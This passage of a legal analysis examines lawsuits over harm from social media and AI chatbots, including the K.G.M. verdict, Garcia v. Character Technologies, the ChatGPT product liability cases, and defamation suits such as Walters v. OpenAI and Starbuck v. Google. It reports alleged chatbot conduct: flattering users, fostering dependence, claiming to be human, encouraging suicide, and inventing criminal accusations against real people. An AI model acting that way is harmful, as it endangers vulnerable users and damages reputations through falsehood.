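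Ten of the 12 jurors agreed on these points, one more than the law required, and the other two consistently disagreed. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. Mark Lanier, her lead lawyer, showed the jurors a jar of M&Ms and said each one stood for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. The jury added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions, which brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

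The two shares add up to 100%, leaving none for TikTok, Snap or anyone who had mistreated K.G.M. at home. The jurors may have allowed for her home life when they chose the $3 million figure, but if they did, nobody outside the jury room can tell how much it affected the amount.

Six million dollars is a small sum for companies worth trillions, but the same sum in each of the roughly 2,000 related suits that Michigan Public counted would total about $12 billion. Many of those plaintiffs would lose, however, or settle for less.

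Michigan Public also reported, incorrectly, that a jury had for the first time found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. The jury found negligence, and Kuhl had thrown out the product claims more than two years earlier. The distinction will matter when a company took reasonable care but its app still hurt someone.

Jurors had to decide whether K.G.M. had suffered "harm". The verdict form did not mention a diagnosis, a physical symptom or severe distress, whereas an English judge would have required a recognized psychiatric illness. This is encouraging for the dependent chatbot user, who has no diagnosis. But she is an adult, and the questions about warnings concerned danger to minors. A company could argue that adults know how tempting an app can be and are able to stop using it.

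### Appeals and settlements

After the verdict, Meta argued to Judge Kuhl that Section 230 protected it because K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platform. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict.

Meta's point is weak as an argument about causation. If K.G.M. would have gone to bed had Instagram shown the same pictures in a feed that stopped after fifty, then both the pictures and the endless feed contributed to her lost sleep, and blaming the pictures would not excuse Meta for the feed. The point is stronger as an argument about Section 230, because no one would scroll through an empty feed. Gonzalez Rogers accepted a similar argument in 2023. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13 (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury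 on social media addiction verdict*).

The second Los Angeles trial would have combined the cases of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said that heavy use of Snapchat and other apps had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, and on November 2, 2026, during jury selection, the plaintiffs' lawyers announced a settlement with Snap as well. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential. The cases are therefore less useful as bellwethers, because lawyers in the remaining suits cannot see what the companies were willing to pay.

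In the federal cases, the companies asked an appeals court to decide the Section 230 question before any trial. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that it had no power to hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued. *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, explains that the companies must now wait until the district court has finished with the case. The ruling strengthens the plaintiffs' position in settlement talks, because a company that expects to win on Section 230 may first have to go through a trial and hand over internal documents. Meta settled with state attorneys general the same month, but legal observers say the agreement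 does not bind individual plaintiffs.

### Physical injury and the DraftKings case

On December 11, 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against DraftKings, an online gambling company, in *De Leon v. DraftKings*. The plaintiffs had challenged the platform's design, much as K.G.M. did. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the judge held that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. The firm advises AI companies on how to defend similar suits, so it had a reason to emphasize the decision.

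On that reading, a New Yorker with K.G.M.'s depression and body dysmorphia could not win a product liability claim unless she also had a physical injury. Kuhl had rejected the same type of claim on the ground that an app is not a product. The European directive removes both obstacles. But K.G.M. won on negligence, and New York's highest court stopped requiring a physical impact in negligence cases in 1961, with *Battalla*. A plaintiff there might do better to allege negligence, although she would still have to persuade a judge that the company owed her a duty.

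### The school districts

Hundreds of school districts sued over the cost of dealing with distracted and disruptive students, including extra discipline, staff training and communication with parents. Kuhl dismissed their claims in the California cases in June 2024, writing that there must be limits (Insurance Journal, 2024). Four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, appealed. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive their negligence and public nuisance claims (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

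A school district's loss, like that of a parent whose child is hit by a car, depends on an injury to someone else. Its claim therefore raises the old worry about unlimited liability on a larger scale. If a district could recover the cost of a student's depression, it is hard to see why the student's future employer or health insurer could not. The districts' best reply is that their costs were foreseeable and large, but the mother in *Thing v. La Chusa* lost even though her distress was foreseeable.

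The federal court has been more receptive. In February 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case of Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky school district and one of more than 1,000 with similar claims. Meta settled with the district in May, avoiding the first federal trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying 1,200 districts remain.

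### How far the verdict reaches

K.G.M.'s verdict shows that a jury can conclude that an app's design harmed one user's mental health, even when she had other reasons to be ill. It does not show that social media causes depression in general, or that it harmed the next plaintiff, whose jury will hear different evidence and may disagree. Neither the jury's findings nor Kuhl's rulings bind other judges, but they can use both as a guide to what might succeed.

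If the companies' appeal leads the California Court of Appeal to publish an opinion on whether Section 230 covers endless feeds, the state's trial judges will have to follow it. Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court in Oakland, would not have to, because Section 230 is a federal law and state courts' interpretations of federal law do not bind federal judges. Only the US Supreme Court could issue a ruling that binds both her and the judges in Los Angeles.

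## Lawsuits over psychological harm from chatbots, 2024 to 2026

In the social media trials, lawyers had to separate an app's design from the pictures and videos its users posted. A chatbot company cannot blame other users in the same way, because its own software composes the replies. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first to test how American courts would treat this difference. In October 2024, she sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters.

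According to her complaint, Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and within a couple of months was addicted to it. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone in his bedroom. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the character.

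The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked the court to dismiss the case. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of it proceed. At that stage she had to assume that everything in the complaint was true and decide whether it would amount to a valid claim, so she did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

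### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because the app's users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that a company can assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller once did for young men in Oklahoma whom state law barred from buying its product. But the defendants still had to show that the characters' words were speech. The Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas. The defendants compared the app's characters to those in video games, and Conway wanted to know how the two were alike.

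Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how platforms remove posts. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners decide to exclude a certain view and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. If they tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and let the tool decide what that covers, it is less clear that any person has chosen a message. Conway thought the characters' replies looked more like the second case. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage", so the defendants could raise the argument again later with more evidence.

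The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court can only question who the speaker is. He suspects that the defendants relied on their users' rights because calling themselves publishers could hurt them in a defamation case. Goldman is right about the word "speech", but the speaker's identity still matters, because if nobody at the company chose a message, only the listener's interest in hearing it is at stake. Goldman is uneasy about defending a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted and harmed himself.

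### The app's design and the characters' ideas

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would defeat the claims for strict product liability. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as one in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit somebody. Conway followed the same reasoning and let the product claims proceed where they concerned flaws in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas that the characters expressed.

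Some of the alleged defects fit this distinction easily. The app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report a problem, and did not let users exclude indecent content. An age check might have kept Sewell off the app whatever the characters said. Conway also counted the characters' human mannerisms as design. The complaint describes characters that stutter, write "Uhm" and insist they are real people. Mannerisms are harder to separate from content, because a character that tells a boy she loves him is both displaying a mannerism and expressing an idea.

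Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing what the app says. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages because, in his view, the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring such checks. That argument weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

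The negligence claim also survived. Conway held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Garcia's allegation that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021 for safety reasons helped to show that the risk was foreseeable. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company also owed Sewell a duty based on a special relationship, because Florida courts base a duty of that kind on physical custody. In many other states, a foreseeable risk would not be enough to support a negligence claim if the user had suffered only distress.

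Conway also let Garcia pursue claims that the defendants had failed to warn her of the dangers, had deceived users with characters that claimed to be human, and had unfairly profited from Sewell's subscription fees and data.

### Why the claim for intentional infliction failed

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and she did not allow Garcia to rewrite it.

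Conway found that the conduct was not outrageous enough. Quoting her own 2014 decision, she wrote that outrageous conduct "typically requires offensive physical contact", and all of Sewell's conversations had taken place on a phone or another device. She also cited an appeals court's view that sexually explicit comments do not meet Florida's standard. In addition, she found that any outrageous conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother. Under the Restatement, a relative can recover if she was present at the time, but Garcia had not known about the conversations.

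The second reason would not affect a living user, because the chatbot addresses its messages to her. The first might defeat her claim, because a chatbot cannot touch anyone. Conway's standard is much stricter than the Restatement's. John Siliznoff won his case even though the garbage collectors who threatened him never touched him. Goldman wishes Conway had explained more fully why the conduct was not outrageous. He also asks why she treated the mother and son as separate people, since Garcia was suing for her son's estate as well as for herself.

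Some summaries are unclear about this part of the ruling. For example, the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists intentional infliction among the claims the defendants tried to have dismissed but does not mention that the court dismissed it.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. They settled with Garcia in January 2026, and Character Technologies entered bankruptcy in October. No court ruled on the merits of Garcia's claims. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to. A bankruptcy usually halts lawsuits against the company, so other people with claims against Character Technologies may have to wait for payment alongside its lenders and suppliers.

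### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of chatbot lawsuits is against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued in August 2025, and lawyers from two of the organizations that had represented Garcia filed seven more cases that November. In its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve cases from several California counties so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines and a bank that had brought one of the later suits opposed it. The court named the group the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" instead of the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", as the lawyers who asked for the grouping had called it.

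By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The February order had paused all the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a judge took charge of them. By early December, the court had apparently neither set a trial date nor published a ruling on whether the claims are legally valid.

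The first eight complaints all concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and harm in or after April 2025. They allege that OpenAI made users psychologically dependent by having the chatbot remember intimate details, imitate human empathy, flatter users, prolong conversations and stay available around the clock. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions that the petition describing these complaints is a partisan document.

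### Deaths, illnesses and legal theories

The table shows the legal theories in the eight complaints that the petition describes, and in two related suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

| Who was harmed | Cases | What the plaintiffs claim |
|---|---|---|
| Users who died | Raine, Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking, Ceccanti | Strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. All but Raine also allege that OpenAI broke the criminal law against encouraging suicide. |
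| Users who survived | Madden, Brooks, Irwin | Strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices |
| A user who killed somebody, and his victim | Soelberg, Adams | Strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices, wrongful death, and claims that pass to the estate |

The petition also lists a wrongful-death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. This is presumably a slip by the lawyers.

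More recent cases follow the same division. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He alleges in his complaint that Mathias had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations and did not alert anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says Hill had longed to communicate with someone who had died, Works had wanted a reliable source of information, and both are recovering. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder also sued over a suicide attempt.

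None of the eight complaints in the petition includes a separate claim for intentional or negligent infliction of emotional distress, although the breast implant lawsuits that the petition cites as a model did include one for intentional infliction. The lawyers had several reasons to leave it out. Relatives who were not present would probably lose such a claim, as Garcia did. California's highest court no longer regards negligent infliction as a separate tort, so a negligence claim already covers it. Living plaintiffs who prove a psychiatric illness can also claim damages for the distress that came with it. Under strict liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness, and a claim about a product's features is less exposed to free-speech defenses than a claim about cruel words.

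This approach leaves some distress without a remedy. California's wrongful-death law compensates relatives for lost support and companionship but not for their grief. Plaintiffs can get only refunds and court orders from the claims for unfair business practices. All three living plaintiffs in the petition allege a delusional disorder, so none resembles the undiagnosed woman in the opening example. Plaintiffs in these cases allege illness as the injury and dependence as its cause.

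### Suits over harm to other people

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. The lawsuit over her death is in a California state court, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued separately over his death in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the federal case because the two overlapped. He refused in April 2026 because the state case might not settle everything in dispute, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

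A woman has also sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. People wounded by a gunman do not need to persuade a court that distress is an injury, but they must show that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers. The best-known duty of this kind comes from a 1976 California decision that requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. The court based that duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI will say that it has no such relationship with its users.

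Another pending suit concerns Google's chatbot, Gemini, on school computers.

### Product or service

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service", according to The National Law Review. If Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove negligence. The families argue that OpenAI made design choices as any manufacturer does, such as giving ChatGPT a memory and making it flatter people.

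In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Kuhl rejected similar claims against social media companies because people use the platforms too differently to share an ordinary expectation. Mathias Habib used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, which supports her point. But people who use a product differently can still share an expectation about its safety. Almost any parent would expect a homework program not to encourage a child to harm himself.

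In California, a design is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This rule would help the families considerably, because OpenAI knows much more than they do about the alternatives it considered.

The National Law Review doubts that the usual analysis of alternative designs suits chatbots, because even their developers cannot explain why a model chooses particular words, and it quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on this point. But if a company can change how its model generally behaves, a plaintiff can propose a safer design without explaining any particular reply. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. This is good evidence that a less flattering version was feasible, though it does not show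 that this version would have prevented anyone's illness.

Even if ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, the theory on which K.G.M. won against Meta and YouTube.

### Songs, books and the First Amendment

For decades American courts have rejected claims that a song, book or game caused a death or injury. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court held that Osbourne owed the young man no duty and that the First Amendment protected the songs, because Osbourne had not urged anyone to take immediate action. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. The federal appeals court for the western states held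 that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Conway's order cites similar rulings on Dungeons & Dragons and on a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing.

Chatbot companies can argue that their software's replies are also ideas expressed in words. If a company must pay whenever words badly affect a vulnerable person, it will stop the chatbot from discussing difficult subjects with anyone. The Habib complaint objects partly to conversations about Stoic philosophy, which is available in any library. Goldman cites a case in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge reasoned that expression does not lose its protection just because it has a strong effect on people.

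The families can use the same precedents. In *McCollum*, the judges stressed that Osbourne had no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". They contrasted him with a radio station that had offered prizes to the first listeners to find its disc jockey as he drove around Los Angeles. Two teenagers chasing the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him, and in 1975 California's highest court upheld a verdict against the station. ChatGPT interacts with one person at a time and responds to what that person has just said. *Winter* also helps the families, because the judges suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product.

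The fact that a chatbot talks with one person supports a duty of care more than it supports denying its words First Amendment protection, since private letters are speech too. But the Supreme Court said in *Snyder*, the funeral picketing case, that speech on purely private matters receives less protection. Some replies may also fall under criminal laws, such as California's ban on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, which four of the first eight complaints rely on. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. If California's judges took the same view, a family would have a stronger claim over a chatbot's practical help than over its expressions of sympathy.

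### Section 230

Section 230 could end some cases even if courts treat ChatGPT as a product and do not treat its replies as speech. It covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. OpenAI's software composed the replies, so the families can argue that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect AI that generates its own content, but a remark at a hearing does not bind any court. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

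A chatbot company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and is responding to the user's own words. In cases about delusions, the user often supplied the idea, and the man in the opening example may have been the first to suggest that he had a mission. But his complaint would be that the chatbot agreed with him, and the software produced that agreement. The defense is somewhat stronger for Character.AI, where users can create characters for others to talk to, though Garcia alleges in her complaint that a character's replies depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

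The two defenses also conflict, because a company that invokes Section 230 has to argue that somebody else provided the words, while a company that claims the First Amendment rights of a speaker has to argue that the words are its own. American defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge is unlikely to accept both for the same message. A company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did.

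If Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's replies, jurors could consider the messages themselves, whereas K.G.M.'s jurors could not consider the posts she had seen. But a judge who followed Conway's distinction might have to tell jurors that the company could be liable for making the chatbot sound human but not for the ideas it expressed.

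## Defamation by chatbots, 2023 to 2026

People who say a chatbot made them ill have to argue about whether its replies are a product, a service or speech. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief has a simpler claim, because the false statement is itself the wrong and courts have compensated people for lost reputations for centuries. The difficulty is proving fault, since nobody at the company wrote the accusation, meant it or knew about it.

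Accidental libel is older than AI. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 1983 case about a telephone directory that misprinted an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". But a chatbot company, unlike a directory's publisher, cannot check each reply before the user sees it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023) reported that popular models would generate false statements about most people. That year, according to Search Engine Journal, an Australian mayor threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery.

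### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it could not open links. He kept asking, and ChatGPT produced an invented summary in which Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzlement. Walters was a nationally syndicated radio host and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the complaint, found within about 90 minutes that the summary was false, and he never published it.

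Walters sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ended the case before trial on three separate grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out.

Cason held first that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. A line under the text box also warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Cason added that Riehl had not believed the output. His disbelief is good evidence that the output did no harm, but a poor reason to find that the accusation was not defamatory, since traditionally a statement could be libelous even if nobody believed it.

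The second ground was fault. Walters had to show at least negligence, which in Georgia means taking less care than a reasonable publisher would. He offered no evidence of what that care would be, and he did not answer OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was careless. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She was right, but Walters could have made a narrower argument. ChatGPT had correctly replied that it could not open the document and then summarized it anyway, and an expert might have testified that OpenAI could have prevented this.

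Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to suspect this particular output was false.

Finally, Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him. He asked for presumed damages because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

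Suppose a radio station manager had asked ChatGPT about Walters, believed the accusation and dropped his show. The third ground would disappear, because Walters could point to a lost contract. The first would be much weaker, since the manager would have seen only the general warnings and had no complaint to check the answer against. The second would be unchanged, because OpenAI's care in building ChatGPT doesn't depend on who reads the output. Walters would still have lost for lack of evidence that OpenAI was careless.

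Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry, because a leading company largely sets the industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

### A solar company's lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after seeing a claim in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Its managers found the same claim in the AI-generated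 answers at the top of Google's results. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that they tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools, and that the company sued in March 2025.

The customers' accounts help establish both publication and damage, because they show that people other than the plaintiff read the statement and that some of them acted on it. The company has claimed more than $24 million, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The company will have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses if a court treats it as a private figure. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the alleged economic losses make the case considerably stronger. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court. The ruling did not address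 whether Google was liable.

Google will probably rely on its warnings that AI answers may contain mistakes. Goldman observes that if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat liability, no suit of this kind can succeed. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters's lawyers comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but" before repeating a rumor. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), Tedone expects Cason's reasoning about reasonable readers to weaken as people come to rely on AI.

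Another reason to doubt that disclaimers should decide these cases is that people can act on an accusation without being sure it is true. A homeowner choosing between two solar contractors may read that one of them may have cheated its customers, and she can simply hire the other. A general warning that some answers are wrong may make her less confident in the accusation, but the contractor may still lose the job.

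### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its AI, so no court ruled on the claim. By that autumn no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

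In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He lists 22 statements that its AI tools generated over about two months, including claims that he had raped a minor, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true. On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Delaware has an unusually low bar at this stage. A plaintiff has to show only that success is possible, and the judge must draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favor.

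That rule explains how Adams treated the AI's alleged statements about itself. Starbuck says Google's AI produced statements that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he treated the AI's output as false on every point except these. Adams answered that she could not assume, before any evidence was in, that all of its output was false. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but let it stand for now. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also discusses this attempt to prove actual malice from a chatbot's own output.

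The attempt is unlikely to survive the next stage. A chatbot normally has no access to records of other people's conversations or to its makers' intentions. It produces text that fits the prompt, so asking for a confession can produce one. Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to generate the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

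Starbuck has better evidence that other people saw such claims. He says a woman asked him whether assault allegations she had seen in a Google tool were true, and that another person believed he had taken part in the riot. He has named neither, and his lawyer admitted that this would probably become a problem. Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so half of Cason's first ground in *Walters* would not help Google there. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of their wording and of who had seen them.

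Google also argued that Tennessee law applied, since Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume damages. Adams found that Starbuck could proceed either way, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as the injury in a defamation case. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack his family over crimes he did not commit, and he has received death threats. He does not need a diagnosis or a physical symptom, but a chatbot user who feared for her life because of something the chatbot told her about herself would have to meet one of the thresholds for distress.

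### Proving that others saw it

Publication requires only one reader other than the person defamed, so a false statement in a private chat can count. The law firm Benesch asks whether a claim weakens if that reader never passes the statement on. It usually does, because the damage is smaller, but the statement has still been published. A person who asks a chatbot about himself and saves the answer has not proved publication, because the saved answer shows only that he read it himself.

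Courts presume that somebody has read an article in a newspaper with a wide circulation. They have no such presumption for chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time. A dentist who asks ten times whether she has ever lost her license may get a false answer three times, but she cannot know what her patients were told. The company may be able to find out from its logs. The chance to demand Google's records may therefore be the most valuable thing Starbuck won in July. Those records could replace the chatbot's figure of 2.8 million with a real one, though they might also show that hardly anyone but Starbuck had asked.

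### Whose statement it is

Benesch lists three candidates for the publisher of a chatbot's accusation: the company, the user who typed the question, and no one.

The argument for holding the user responsible draws on the terms of service that OpenAI cited in Georgia, which require users to check the output and "take ultimate responsibility" for anything they publish. The argument works when a user posts the accusation online, because the user is then repeating it. It works poorly for Riehl, who asked for a summary of a court document and wasn't trying to accuse Walters of anything.

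According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, the law normally traces harm caused by an object back to a person or company, though some scholars believe that unpredictable AI leaves a gap in responsibility. The usual approach could apply to a chatbot's statements even if, as some argue, they have no speaker because no human chose the words.

Most scholars who have written about defamation by chatbots think the company behind the chatbot can be held liable. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, reasons that a company's false communication can be defamatory whether the error came from a human writer or from a human who built the technology. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports a consensus that such companies are not mere platforms and should not have platforms' defenses. In *Can AI Libel You*, Volokh and Bambauer conclude that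 Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for what its own AI generates.

Google's AI Overview, the summary it places above search results, linked a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary to scams. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that such summaries are Google's own content and not just search results, so Google could not use the protections that EU law gives to hosts and search engines. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), those protections make these services liable only for content they know to be unlawful and fail to remove. The court banned Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned narrow errors and that it would appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

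The publishers had asked for an order to stop, not for compensation, so they did not have to prove that anyone at Google was careless or that they had lost money. Such an order avoids the hardest parts of *Walters* and suits a victim who finds the error early, but it would not bring back Wolf River's customers.

### Notice as the test of fault

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that under existing law, a company can be at fault for a chatbot's false statement either because it made a careless design error or because it kept publishing the statement despite knowing it was false. The second is much easier to prove, because a dated letter can show what the company knew, whereas proving a design error requires experts and access to the company's files.

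The Munich publishers' lawyers wrote Google such a letter on February 2, 2026, emailed it the same day, and filled in Google's online form after Google replied that it could not process the email. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court found that Google could have compared its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. The publishers might therefore have won even under a rule that made Google responsible only after a warning.

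Starbuck's case shows how notice can become complicated. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had linked him to a white supremacist. An employee emailed him to offer help, and two months later wrote that she had failed and had resigned. He sent letters to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements in his suit came after them. But the court has not seen the letters, and a complaint about one fabrication does not give a company notice of the next. According to an analysis of *Walters* from AEI, a Washington think tank, actual malice requires awareness that the specific output was probably false, and knowing that chatbots make mistakes is not enough. The plaintiff must also prove that the people responsible for the publication had this awareness. Google says its lawyers are not those people, and Adams put off deciding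 the point.

If courts read that strictly, notice would be nearly useless against software that rewords its accusations every day. A more workable rule would depend on the person and subject of the accusation, not its exact wording. A company that knows its chatbot keeps falsely accusing one named man of sex crimes has far more specific knowledge than one that knows only that its software sometimes makes mistakes. It could stop the chatbot from answering questions about his criminal record unless the chatbot can cite a source. If the company does nothing, a jury could reasonably call that reckless.

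Even then, notice does not help with harm that occurs before the victim finds out. Wolf River learned of the false claim from customers who had already left, so to recover for those contracts, it will have to prove that Google designed or tested its system carelessly. Canadian law has traditionally held publishers liable for libel without proof of fault. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler, sued Google in Canada after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. He says he lost a concert because of it. The false summary no longer appears. If the court treats Google as the publisher, he may not need to show that anyone at the company knew about the summary.

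## Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

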